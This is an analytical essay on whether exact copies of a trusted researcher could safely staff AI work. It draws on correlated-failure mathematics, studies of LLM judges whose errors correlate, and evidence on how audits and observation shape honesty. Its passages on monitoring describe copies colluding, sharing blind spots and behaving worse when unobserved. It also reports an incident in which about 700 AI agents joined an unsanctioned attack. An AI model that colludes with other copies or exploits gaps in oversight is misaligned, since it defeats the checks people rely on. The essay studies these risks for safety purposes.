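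Bose also replaced the lines with invented symbols. When told to be warm and cooperative, one of those two models had conformed 46% of the time in the named classic version, but it conformed 4% of the time with the symbols. He found no sign of the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. Most of his tests used only one model, so they don't show that every human-like result comes from memory. Peng and colleagues found something similar, though. Their twins strongly favoured the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

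I have found no experiment that tests whether imitations reproduce the effects of fatigue. The nearest evidence, on mental load, suggests that they don't do so reliably. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models reproduced people's preference for keeping things as they are and their sensitivity to how a choice is worded. But they reproduced the way a demanding conversation changes these biases only when instructed to simulate bias, and then they exaggerated.

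### Different weaknesses in the same task

One of Peng's 19 studies shows how an imitation can lose one weakness and gain another. People and their twins rated how likely they would be to share news articles. The people said that an article's source mattered to them, but they were not significantly more likely to share articles from trustworthy sources. The twins did prefer trustworthy sources, as the people had claimed to.

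Likes also swayed the twins much more than the people they imitated. Nearly all the twins preferred articles with 2,000 likes to articles with 20, while the people had no significant preference. Yet the twins rated the number of likes as the *least* important thing about an article. Someone could use fake likes to spread a false story through the twins, which wouldn't have worked nearly as well on the people.

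Current imitations reproduce some human weaknesses, miss others and have some of their own. This is reasonable evidence that learning from people tends to pass on their weaknesses, but we can't infer the failure rate $r(x)$ of an exact copy from it. If an imitation gives in to 5% of persuasion attempts, the person it imitates might also give in to 5%, or might give in to only 1%, with the underlying model accounting for the rest. Where an imitation lacks a weakness the person has, it has copied the person inaccurately, so the missing weakness isn't evidence that an exact copy would be safer.

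### What a proper test would need

Researchers would have to put the person and the model under the same pressure to separate the person's weaknesses from the model's. Peng's studies already match each person with their own twin, but they mostly concern opinions, preferences and small choices. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) similarly criticizes Park's results because they come from questionnaires and set tasks, with no follow-up over time.

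A study could recruit 300 professionals who agree to unannounced tests at work over the following year, much as employees already receive fake phishing emails. Researchers would build an imitation of each person from records that end before the tests begin. Each person and their imitation would then get the same task, such as deciding whether a safety report is ready to sign. Some versions, chosen at random, would add pressure, such as an impatient message from a manager or a persuasive argument with a false premise. For ethical reasons, the tests could tempt people only into minor breaches, like skipping a required check. The scenarios would also have to be new and not reveal what they are testing.

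A few weeks later, each person gets a different task with the same kind of pressure, because repeating the first one would partly test their memory. The benchmark for the imitation is how well the person's first response predicts their second. The imitation should also predict that person's responses better than an imitation of a colleague does. If both do equally well, the researchers have captured what people in that job have in common and little about the individual.

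The scoring should reward an imitation for matching the person's probability of giving in. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the person gave in and 0 if they didn't. Lower scores are better. For someone who gives in 20% of the time, predicting 20% scores 0.16 on average, while predicting that they will never give in scores 0.20. The Brier score therefore favours the exact copy, unlike a count of matching answers. Park and colleagues have already scored survey predictions this way for 200 of their participants.

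Rare failures would remain a problem. If someone resisted 300 independent attempts, their true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. If each attempt took 14 minutes, that would be 700 hours of one person's time, and they would have realized they were being tested long before the end. Ten attempts on each of the 300 professionals would also total 3,000, but would only show whether the imitations' failure rates were right on average. A developer who planned to copy one of the 300 would have only ten attempts on that person to judge by.

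## What changes when every worker is a copy of the same person?

A company that could copy one trusted researcher would probably make several copies. Some might run experiments, others review the results, and others decide whether to release the system. Dividing the work among different people is a safeguard, because a colleague will often notice mistakes that the person who did the work missed. A copy reviewing another copy's work might notice far fewer, depending on why the original person makes mistakes.

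### What identical copies share

Exact copies needn't all respond to the same input in the same way. If the original misreads a certain chart one time in 100, every copy that sees the chart has a 1% chance of misreading it, and luck decides which ones do. Two copies will both misread it about once in 10,000 times. But if the original misreads it because they learned the wrong definition of a term, every copy will misread it every time. (This assumes that each copy makes its own random choices. If engineers gave the copies the same input and the same sequence of random numbers, even their lapses would coincide.)

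Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If copies of him worked together, it is very unlikely that more than one would feel this at the same time, so he thinks a well-organised group could make such disasters much rarer, perhaps one day in a billion. He calls this reliability amplification. But if a clever argument would convince him to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies of him would produce ten saboteurs. Making such arguments harder to find is a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

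The average failure rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. With $D(x)$ and $r(x)$ as before, the average rate and the probability that $n$ copies all fail on the same input are

$$\bar r = \sum_x D(x)\,r(x), \qquad P(\text{all fail}) = \sum_x D(x)\,r(x)^n.$$

Suppose one researcher has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any input, while another always fails on the same 1 in 1,000 inputs and never on the rest. Ten copies of the first would all fail together about once in $10^{30}$ inputs, but ten copies of the second would do so once in 1,000. Because both researchers fail equally often on average, an employer could tell them apart only by giving each of them the same tasks many times.

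Copies working on the same project will usually have read different files and had different conversations. But they will fail separately only if these differences affect whether they fail. For example, if the original person learned a wrong definition at university, it will mislead every copy, whatever each one read that morning.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. Parts tend to wear out at different times, so a spare helps a lot. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same isn't automatically true of software design faults, which several versions may share.

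The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures have a cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest happen independently. If each component fails with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) \approx \beta q + \bigl[(1-\beta)q\bigr]^n.$$

Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it once in a million cases. If a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a cause they all share, the probability is $0.001 + 0.009^3$, or about once in 1,000. The panel then fails a thousand times as often, although each reviewer is as accurate as before. Two reviewers would both miss the fault about once in 925 cases, so the third adds very little, and even thirty would all miss it about once in 1,000.

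A copied reviewer gives the same result if the original has a blind spot that covers one report in 1,000 and misses about 0.9% of faults in the other reports through random lapses. The figure of a tenth is invented. Different people can also fail for the same reasons, since some faults are hard for everyone to spot and reviewers who trained together may have learned the same bad habits. But copies share *all* their training, so it's reasonable to expect a larger $\beta$ for them than for a mixed team.

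### How much a crowd of copies knows

We can also ask how many independent opinions a group is worth. If $n$ judges' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a smaller panel, of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

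With a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, 100 judges are equivalent to about 3 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 3.3 here. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for groups of AI agents. When the correlation is positive, some variance remains no matter how many agents there are.

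For exact copies that all see the same input, $\rho$ is the variance of the failure rate $r(x)$ across inputs, divided by $\bar r(1 - \bar r)$. If $r(x)$ is the same for every input, $\rho$ is 0 and each copy adds an independent check. If $r(x)$ is always either 0 or 1, $\rho$ is 1 because the copies all succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them provide no more checking than one.

The reviewer with the blind spot has a $\rho$ of about 0.1, so no number of copies can count as more than about ten reviewers. But $\rho$ also depends on which reports the copies receive. If an attacker discovers the blind spot and exploits it in one report in 20, $\rho$ rises to about 0.85, and even unlimited copies count as only about 1.2 reviewers. An organisation could therefore measure a low correlation in ordinary work and badly overestimate how well its copies would hold up against someone who had studied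 them.

Mixed groups also need care, because near-identical members can outvote everyone else. *Hidden Clones* (2026) makes this point about families of related AI models. A large family whose members nearly always err together provides about one independent vote, but an ordinary count gives it one vote per member. Likewise, six copies of one researcher could outvote five different people who together might have far more independent information.

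### Votes and two-person rules

The effective number measures independent information, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. To predict that, we need to look at particular inputs. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a modern version of Condorcet's eighteenth-century result. The majority of a large enough panel of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

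Copies that see the same input have separate random lapses, so in that sense they vote independently, and the rule applies to each input in turn. A large panel of copies will therefore choose whatever the original would choose more than half the time. Suppose the original gets 5% of ordinary decisions wrong, but one decision in ten is misleading, and the original gets 60% of those wrong. The original's overall error rate is then 10.5%. Panels of copies compare as follows with panels of different people who each have the same overall error rate but err independently.

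| Size of panel | Majority wrong, copies | Majority wrong, independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| 101 | 9.8% | practically never |

Adding more than five copies makes the panel worse. Five are enough to remove most of the mistakes on ordinary decisions, and each extra vote makes the panel more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones. On those, the panel of 101 will vote for the wrong answer by about 60 to 40, which a manager might well take as a good reason to go ahead.

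A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to do something dangerous, such as opening a vault or launching a missile. Two copies of the same person still provide some protection against accidents. If each has an independent 1% chance of pressing the wrong button, both will press it only once in 10,000 times. But the rule exists largely to guard against people who press the button on purpose. In the screening example, 1 in 4,750 people who passed would betray the trust placed in them. The chance that two of them are both betrayers is about 1 in 22.6 million if they are chosen independently, but still 1 in 4,750 if one is a copy of the other.

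A human traitor also has to find an accomplice, which means asking a colleague who may report them. A copy can make a very good guess at how its colleague will answer.

A second copy offers more protection when someone has persuaded the first to do harm than when someone has exploited a flaw the copies always had, provided that the persuasive argument doesn't reach the second copy. But the convinced copy may well repeat the argument in the memo it writes to justify its decision, and the second copy probably wouldn't find that memo silly, even if a different person might.

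### A thousand people or a thousand copies

None of this makes copies more dangerous on average. Compare a workforce of 1,000 different people, each with a 1-in-4,750 chance of being a betrayer, with 1,000 copies of one such person. The expected number of betrayers is 0.21 in both cases. Among the people, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{4{,}750}\right)^{1000} \approx 19\%,$$

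and most of the time there would be exactly one, with 999 honest colleagues. Among the copies, there is a 99.98% chance of no betrayers and a 0.02% chance of 1,000.

Which workforce is safer depends on how many betrayers it takes to cause a disaster. The table gives the chance of having enough.

| Betrayers needed | 1,000 different people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.02% |
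| 3 | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 0.02% |
| 10 | less than one in a trillion | 0.02% |

Copies are about 900 times safer when one person can do the harm alone, such as by leaking a secret that every employee knows. When a disaster requires four or more betrayers, different people are safer, and the gap soon becomes enormous as that number rises. Most organisations split up keys, passwords and authority to try to make their worst possible outcomes require that many people. A company that kept those arrangements but replaced its staff with copies would lose its protection against the outcomes it most wanted to prevent.

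The calculation somewhat exaggerates how much riskier copies are, because it assumes that real people betray independently of one another. Betrayers recruit friends and relatives, as in the case of Kendall Myers and his wife, and employees of one company may all resent the same pay cut. The chance of ten betrayers among 1,000 real people is surely much higher than one in a trillion, but it would have to be hundreds of millions of times higher to match the figure for copies.

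Some copies could betray the company while others do not, because betrayal often depends on circumstances, which can differ from one copy to another. Suppose that 1 in 475 vetted people would betray an employer who treated them badly, and that one worker in ten has reason to feel badly treated. The overall rate is still 1 in 4,750. If the 1,000 workers are different people, the chance of at least one betrayer remains 19%. If they are copies, there is a 0.21% chance that the original is someone who would react this way, in which case about 100 of them would betray the company. Compared with a case where either all the copies betray the company or none do, the worst case is ten times smaller and ten times more likely, and the expected number of betrayers is again 0.21.

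### Programs that failed together

There is no workforce of copied people to study, but software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the result that most versions agreed on. If one of three versions made a mistake, the matching results from the other two would be used instead. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and reports that people have begun experimenting with it again, because language models can now write extra versions cheaply.

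*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests.

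Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, only about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some mistakes were slips, such as typing the wrong letter in a list of coordinates. Others were misunderstandings. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form, which should be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made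 several of the same mistakes as others.

If 27 copies of one student had written the programs, they would presumably have made different slips, since slips depend on luck. But if that student didn't know that cosines cause rounding problems, none of the copies would know it either. We'd therefore expect copies to fail together more often than these students did, and the students already failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

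About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that compilers and ordinary testing tend to catch faults unique to one program but miss those that come from misconceptions many people share. Something similar could happen in an organisation made up of copies. Copies that had a lapse would disagree with copies that hadn't, so the organisation would find and fix its lapses but keep the mistakes on which every copy agreed.

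The experiment had limits. The programmers were students, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and they all solved one problem. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it showed voting to be less reliable than the theory predicts, not useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it.

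For the most critical systems, experiments may be unable to settle whether different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, testing can't justify assuming that they do. The same would apply to copies of a researcher, because no one could find out whether they would betray their employer together without seeing them do it.

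### Shared errors among language models

More recent evidence comes from language models, which companies now use in panels to grade other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

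Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of similar accuracy. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of the humans agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

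Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding eight other models, five of them much weaker, raised that number to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. Independence helps little if the judges are bad, so three copies of an excellent reviewer might still beat three different mediocre ones.

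Different people also share errors, though apparently fewer. By Kohli's estimate, ten human annotators counted as between 4 and 6 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. At the human correlations, 100 people count as between 3 and 9 independent ones. An organisation that switched to copies would lose a handful of independent opinions, many fewer than the size of its staff suggests.

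All of these comparisons involve different models. Repeated runs of one model on the same input are a closer parallel, because they are exact copies in the sense used here. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, plan a task many times and chose the most common plan. When that plan was wrong, a separate round of runs chose the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.5 of a single ordinary run, because the runs kept misreading scenes in the same way.

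Models differ in how often their repeated runs agree. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote, five times each. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama for 84–90%. Using all five runs did not significantly reduce either model's error for the group of voters that model represented worst.

A person might be less consistent than Claude and so gain more from being copied, but Vul and Pashler's experiment suggests the gain would still be modest.

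Copies can also behave very differently when their situations differ. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on another company, and the rest did not. However, the agents ran on more than one model, so they were not all copies of each other.

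## How much of people's good conduct depends on outside checks, and which would a copy lose?

A copy and its original may differ most in who watches them and what happens if they are caught misbehaving. The harm formula separated a person's failure rate from the checks on that person, but we can't use it to work out how much of a trusted person's good conduct comes from character. An exact copy would keep whatever part does, but it may lose some of the part that depends on auditors, colleagues and the fear of prison.

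### Two accounts of trustworthiness

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that a just man with such a ring would behave much like an unjust one, because people act well mainly when they can't get away with acting badly. Socrates spends most of the rest of the book arguing that a just person has good reason to stay just even when nobody can see.

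In an essay of 1741, David Hume advised anyone writing a constitution to assume that every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. He admitted that this assumption is false, since most people care about their honour. But he thought honour restrains people much less in large groups, because a man who serves his own party can count on its approval and soon stops caring what outsiders think. A copy surrounded by other copies would be in an unusually like-minded group, so honour might restrain it even less.

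The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust in terms of self-interest. In his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, he argued that I trust you with something when I think you have a reason to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, since your interests have come to include mine. A copy that expects to be switched off this afternoon has no relationship to continue, so a person could be trustworthy in Hardin's sense while a perfect copy with the same character was not.

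Many philosophers want trust to mean more than this. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses the common distinction that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. Koskinen is convinced by the view that scientists have to trust one another, because no member of a large collaboration can check everything, and that such trust is appropriate only toward those who can take responsibility for what they do. But scientists also review one another's papers and keep records so that other experts can check the work later, rather than relying on character alone.

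We can put both accounts into one rough rule. Suppose a person gives in to a temptation when

$$g > k + \pi L,$$

where $g$ is what they would gain, $k$ is what it would cost their conscience, $\pi$ is how likely they think they are to get caught, and $L$ is what they would lose if they were. Nobody works this out before deciding whether to steal. But it shows where the accounts differ, because Glaucon's story makes $k$ close to zero, while Hardin's shopkeeper or business partner stays honest mainly because of $L$. In the same situation, an exact copy has the original's $k$. Its $\pi$ and $L$ depend on what it believes about a situation that may be quite different.

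### Taxes, roads and clean hands

Taxes offer some of the best evidence on outside checks, because governments can compare income that someone else reports with income that only the taxpayer knows about. According to the IRS's latest figures, in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), Americans misreport about 1% of income when the payer both reports it and withholds tax, as employers do with wages. They misreport 6% when the payer reports it but doesn't withhold tax, and 55% when there is little or no outside reporting, as with the profits of many self-employed people.

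These percentages come from tax years 2014 to 2016, and the projections for 2022 assume that people's behaviour hasn't changed since. They also include honest mistakes, which are easier to make in a small business's accounts than on a wage slip. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, estimates that fraud costs about 2–6% of the tax owed, while the IRS projects that people fail to pay 15% voluntarily and on time. People who choose to run a cash business may also differ from people who choose a salary. The jump from 1% to 55% is still too large to be explained by arithmetic errors, but it doesn't measure the share of people who cheat when they can.

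A Danish experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to random members of both groups. Audited taxpayers reported more income the following year, and so did those who received a letter, especially if it gave a high chance of an audit. Because the audits and letters were assigned at random, differences in character can't explain these increases.

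The first round of audits found that people had evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and on 37% of the income they reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income. Overall, then, Danes concealed only about

$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 37\% \approx 2.1\%.$$

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, attributes the low evasion rate more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. If so, that total alone is poor evidence that Danes are extraordinarily honest. The explanation seems right for the 0.3%, but people also declared 63% of the income that the authorities couldn't easily see, and fear of an audit may not account for all of that.

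The United States is now running a less controlled version of this experiment. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS lost almost 10,000 auditing and collections staff between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, and that revenue from audits fell by 35% in fiscal 2025. Tax lawyers quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s New Tax Mantra* say more of their clients want to cut corners or cheat, though this evidence is only anecdotal so far. Total tax revenue still rose by 4.2%, possibly because the economy was growing and employers kept reporting and withholding as before.

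Even strong checks can leave a lot of misconduct in place. Benjamin Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He had officials in some villages told in advance that they would certainly be audited, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points, from around 28%, so more than two thirds of the losses remained. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which is harder for an auditor to object to.

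In a hospital, being watched may work more as a reminder than as a threat. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic counters to record how often staff at a Toronto hospital used soap and gel dispensers. When a human auditor was in sight, staff used the nearby dispensers about three times as often as when there was none. The staff already knew they were supposed to clean their hands and agreed with the rule, and few of them can have wanted to infect a patient.

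### Honesty without an audience

Laboratory evidence goes against Glaucon's prediction. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and receive more money the higher the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With an ordinary die, the average report would be 3.5 if everyone told the truth and 6 if everyone lied to earn the most. Giving up three quarters of the possible gain corresponds to an average report of about 4.1.

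The best-fitting explanation was that people want both to be honest and to *look* honest. Someone who reports a six knows it might look suspicious, even though nobody can prove a lie. So the die roller isn't quite as free from scrutiny as someone made invisible by the ring of Gyges.

People are also surprisingly honest with lost property. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Each wallet held business cards with the owner's email address. About 40% of people given a wallet without money contacted the owner, compared with 51% of those given one with about $13. In three countries the researchers also tried about $94, and the share rose to 72%. They suggest that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like theft,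 and that people don't want to see themselves as thieves.

About half of the people with the $13 wallets never emailed the owner. Some may have kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner to come back. Later researchers working in China have criticised emails as a measure of honesty for this reason. The sums are also small compared with what a spy or a rival company might offer. But a theory on which $k$ is zero can't explain why more money made people more honest.

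Checks can even make people behave worse. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one player decide how many of 120 points to give up for a second player, who received two points for each one. The second player could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. The first players gave about 18 points on average when the second player imposed a minimum of 10, and about 23 when the second player chose not to. Many seemed to take the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less in return. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times and found the same resentment, but it was usually too weak to cancel out the benefit of the minimum, so it's probably not a good reason to abolish audits.

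### Why there is no single percentage

Under the rule above, the effect of checks depends on the size of the temptation, so we can't attribute, say, 60% of good conduct to character and 40% to checks, and then take 40% off for a copy. Suppose that, in money terms, a researcher's conscience counts for £2,000 against taking a bribe and the risk of getting caught counts for another £10,000. She will refuse £500 and accept £50,000 whether or not anyone is watching. The checks change her decision only for offers between £2,000 and £12,000.

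If 2 of the 100 bribes she is offered in her career fall in that range and the rest are small, checks account for 2% of her refusals. If 50 do, checks account for half. Her character is the same in both careers, so the percentage depends partly on what people offer her.

The two parts of the rule also affect each other. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, imposing a check seems to have lowered $k$ for many players. Over a lifetime, checks may instead raise $k$, since most people learned to be honest from parents and teachers who caught them when they weren't. An adult who no longer needs watching may once have needed a lot of it, and a copy of that adult would inherit the honesty it produced.

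### What a good record is evidence of

The people who choose an original will rely heavily on that person's record. But a record made under observation estimates $r(x)$ only for observed situations. If the Toronto hospital had counted only what its auditors saw, it would have thought its staff behaved better than they did.

Suppose that colleagues or auditors look at 95% of a researcher's work. She does something harmful on 1 in 10,000 of the tasks they look at and on 1 in 100 of the others. Her true failure rate is

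$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}700}.$$

Her employer sees only the failure rate of 1 in 10,000, because we assume nobody checks the rest of her work. If the company then runs an exact copy that knows it is entirely unobserved, the copy will fail on 1 in 100 tasks. That is a hundred times as often as everyone expected from her record, even though the copy is perfect and the record is accurate.

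A longer record doesn't solve this. A colleague who fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks, whether or not anyone is looking, is just as likely as she is to produce any given record of observed work. By Bayes' rule, then, even a very long record shouldn't change the odds of which of them produced it. Thirty years of excellent supervised work is a good reason to trust someone with supervised work, but it doesn't show whether they would do as well unsupervised.

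More useful evidence comes from occasions when the person thought nobody would look and somebody later did, such as a random audit of tax returns already filed. Another example is a researcher who admits a mistake in an old paper that no one else would have found. Such occasions tend to be few, and the stakes are usually low. Returning a wallet at 25 shows something about a person, but not much about how they would run a laboratory with the cameras off.

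### Does honesty need some chance of getting caught?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) considers how to make a hypothetical brain-like AI safe by giving it something like the human drive to win the approval of people one admires. He was unsure for a long time whether the resulting good behaviour would depend on a slim chance of getting caught, so he wrote the question up as an argument between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist.

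The pessimist argues from Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, and this comes to mind because being found out is at least faintly plausible. A vastly more capable AI could think of lies whose exposure was practically inconceivable, so it wouldn't imagine being caught and nothing would hold it back. On this view, the desire for approval produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, and can't be expected to do more.

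The optimist answers that people also take pride in their virtues, and may care how they would look to someone who could never catch them, such as a cartoon character, without plotting to brainwash that character into liking them. The pessimist concedes that pride may work for a while but thinks it needs to be renewed by real experiences of approval and disapproval. People do start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, saying he had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed pretty sane and humble. And if human niceness does need renewing, perhaps engineers could find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

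The pessimist doubts they could, because of a dilemma. A mind that keeps learning right and wrong from other people's reactions will eventually reach situations so unfamiliar that those reactions are a bad guide. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, though he notes that human societies face the same choice.

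The optimist's best argument comes from a closer look at the pessimist's first example. Byrnes dislikes the idea of being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident that he's right, even if he knows they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more than the lie. He seems to care about living up to his image of himself as honest and correct, in private as well as in public.

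Byrnes believes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in people or machines with the right sort of pride. He is more hopeful about pride that grows out of something a person already loves. Someone who hates being confused, for example, may come to take pride in explaining things truthfully. He worries more about pride that comes from pleasing people one admires, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest and earns much the same approval.

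This is introspection by one man, who describes himself as more neurotic than most, so we can't infer from it how common the right sort of pride is. It also concerns a machine that engineers could redesign, whereas adjusting an exact copy's need for approval would make it inexact. But an exact copy is no cleverer than its original, so it can't think of undetectable lies that the original couldn't, unless running faster gives it longer to plan.

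Of the pessimist's points, the one about isolation applies best to copies. A copy restarted every morning will always remember recent human company, but one that keeps its memories could work alone for what feels like decades, and we have little idea how that would affect a person's honesty.

### The ordinary checks, one by one

The law works mainly through $L$, by threatening people with fines and prison. Neither means much to a copy with no money and no body. Martin and Mercer say it's unclear whether AIs could be accountable in any meaningful sense, and that nobody agrees on who should be accountable until that is settled. In their comparison of security measures for people and AI, the nearest equivalent to disciplinary action is decommissioning. That might deter an emulation that wants to go on living, but would hardly deter one that will be switched off after its task anyway. The copy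 would keep its original's habit of obeying the law, but would respond to the threat of punishment only if it thought the threat applied. The law would still apply to the company, which gives the company a reason to monitor the copy.

Pay and career prospects disappear more completely, since nobody needs to pay a copy or promote it. But many temptations disappear too. A copy that can't spend anything has no use for the Soviet money that was useful to a sergeant living on $250 a month. In terms of the rule, $g$ falls as well as $L$. The copy might have new temptations instead, such as an offer to keep it running or to pass a message to the family it remembers. A company could restore part of this check by rewarding the original when the copies do well, because a fresh copy would presumably care about the original's family as much as the original does. As with the law, the copy would have to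 believe that the reward was real.

Reputation depends on other people connecting what someone does today with the same individual tomorrow. A copy that lasts for one task has no name of its own to protect, so Hardin's kind of trust has no basis. But it shares a name with its original and every other copy, and one scandal could put all of them out of work. A copy that identifies with the others therefore has more to lose than any employee, while one that sees itself as a separate person with an hour to live has almost nothing to lose. It's hard to know in advance which view someone would take, and the person's own prediction may be unreliable. Part of this check probably survives as habit, since the die rollers wanted to look honest even to researchers they might never meet again.

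Colleagues keep people in check because their presence makes some behaviour embarrassing and because they notice mistakes. A copy working alone loses both checks, though it keeps whatever it has absorbed of their standards. If it runs a hundred times faster than a person, a human colleague's next-day reply will feel more than three months late, so the copy will soon stop asking. Other copies could answer at once, but they share its blind spots.

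Koskinen has a similar worry about science, where researchers increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody fully understands and that can't take responsibility for their results. Her argument is about tools such as image classifiers. An emulated scientist might be able to take responsibility, and colleagues could then trust it in the full sense, provided they kept up the reviewing and record-keeping that normally go with such trust. It is more doubtful whether a language model that imitates the same scientist's writing could be trusted in this way.

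Auditors can inspect a copy's work just as they can a person's, so whether a copy loses this check depends on the deployer. The loss can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a company's auditors have time to read one in ten of a researcher's reports. The company replaces her with a thousand copies, each as productive as she was, and hires no more auditors. The auditors will now read one report in 10,000. Even if the copies don't know this and behave as though the old rate still applied, the auditors will miss nearly every failure.

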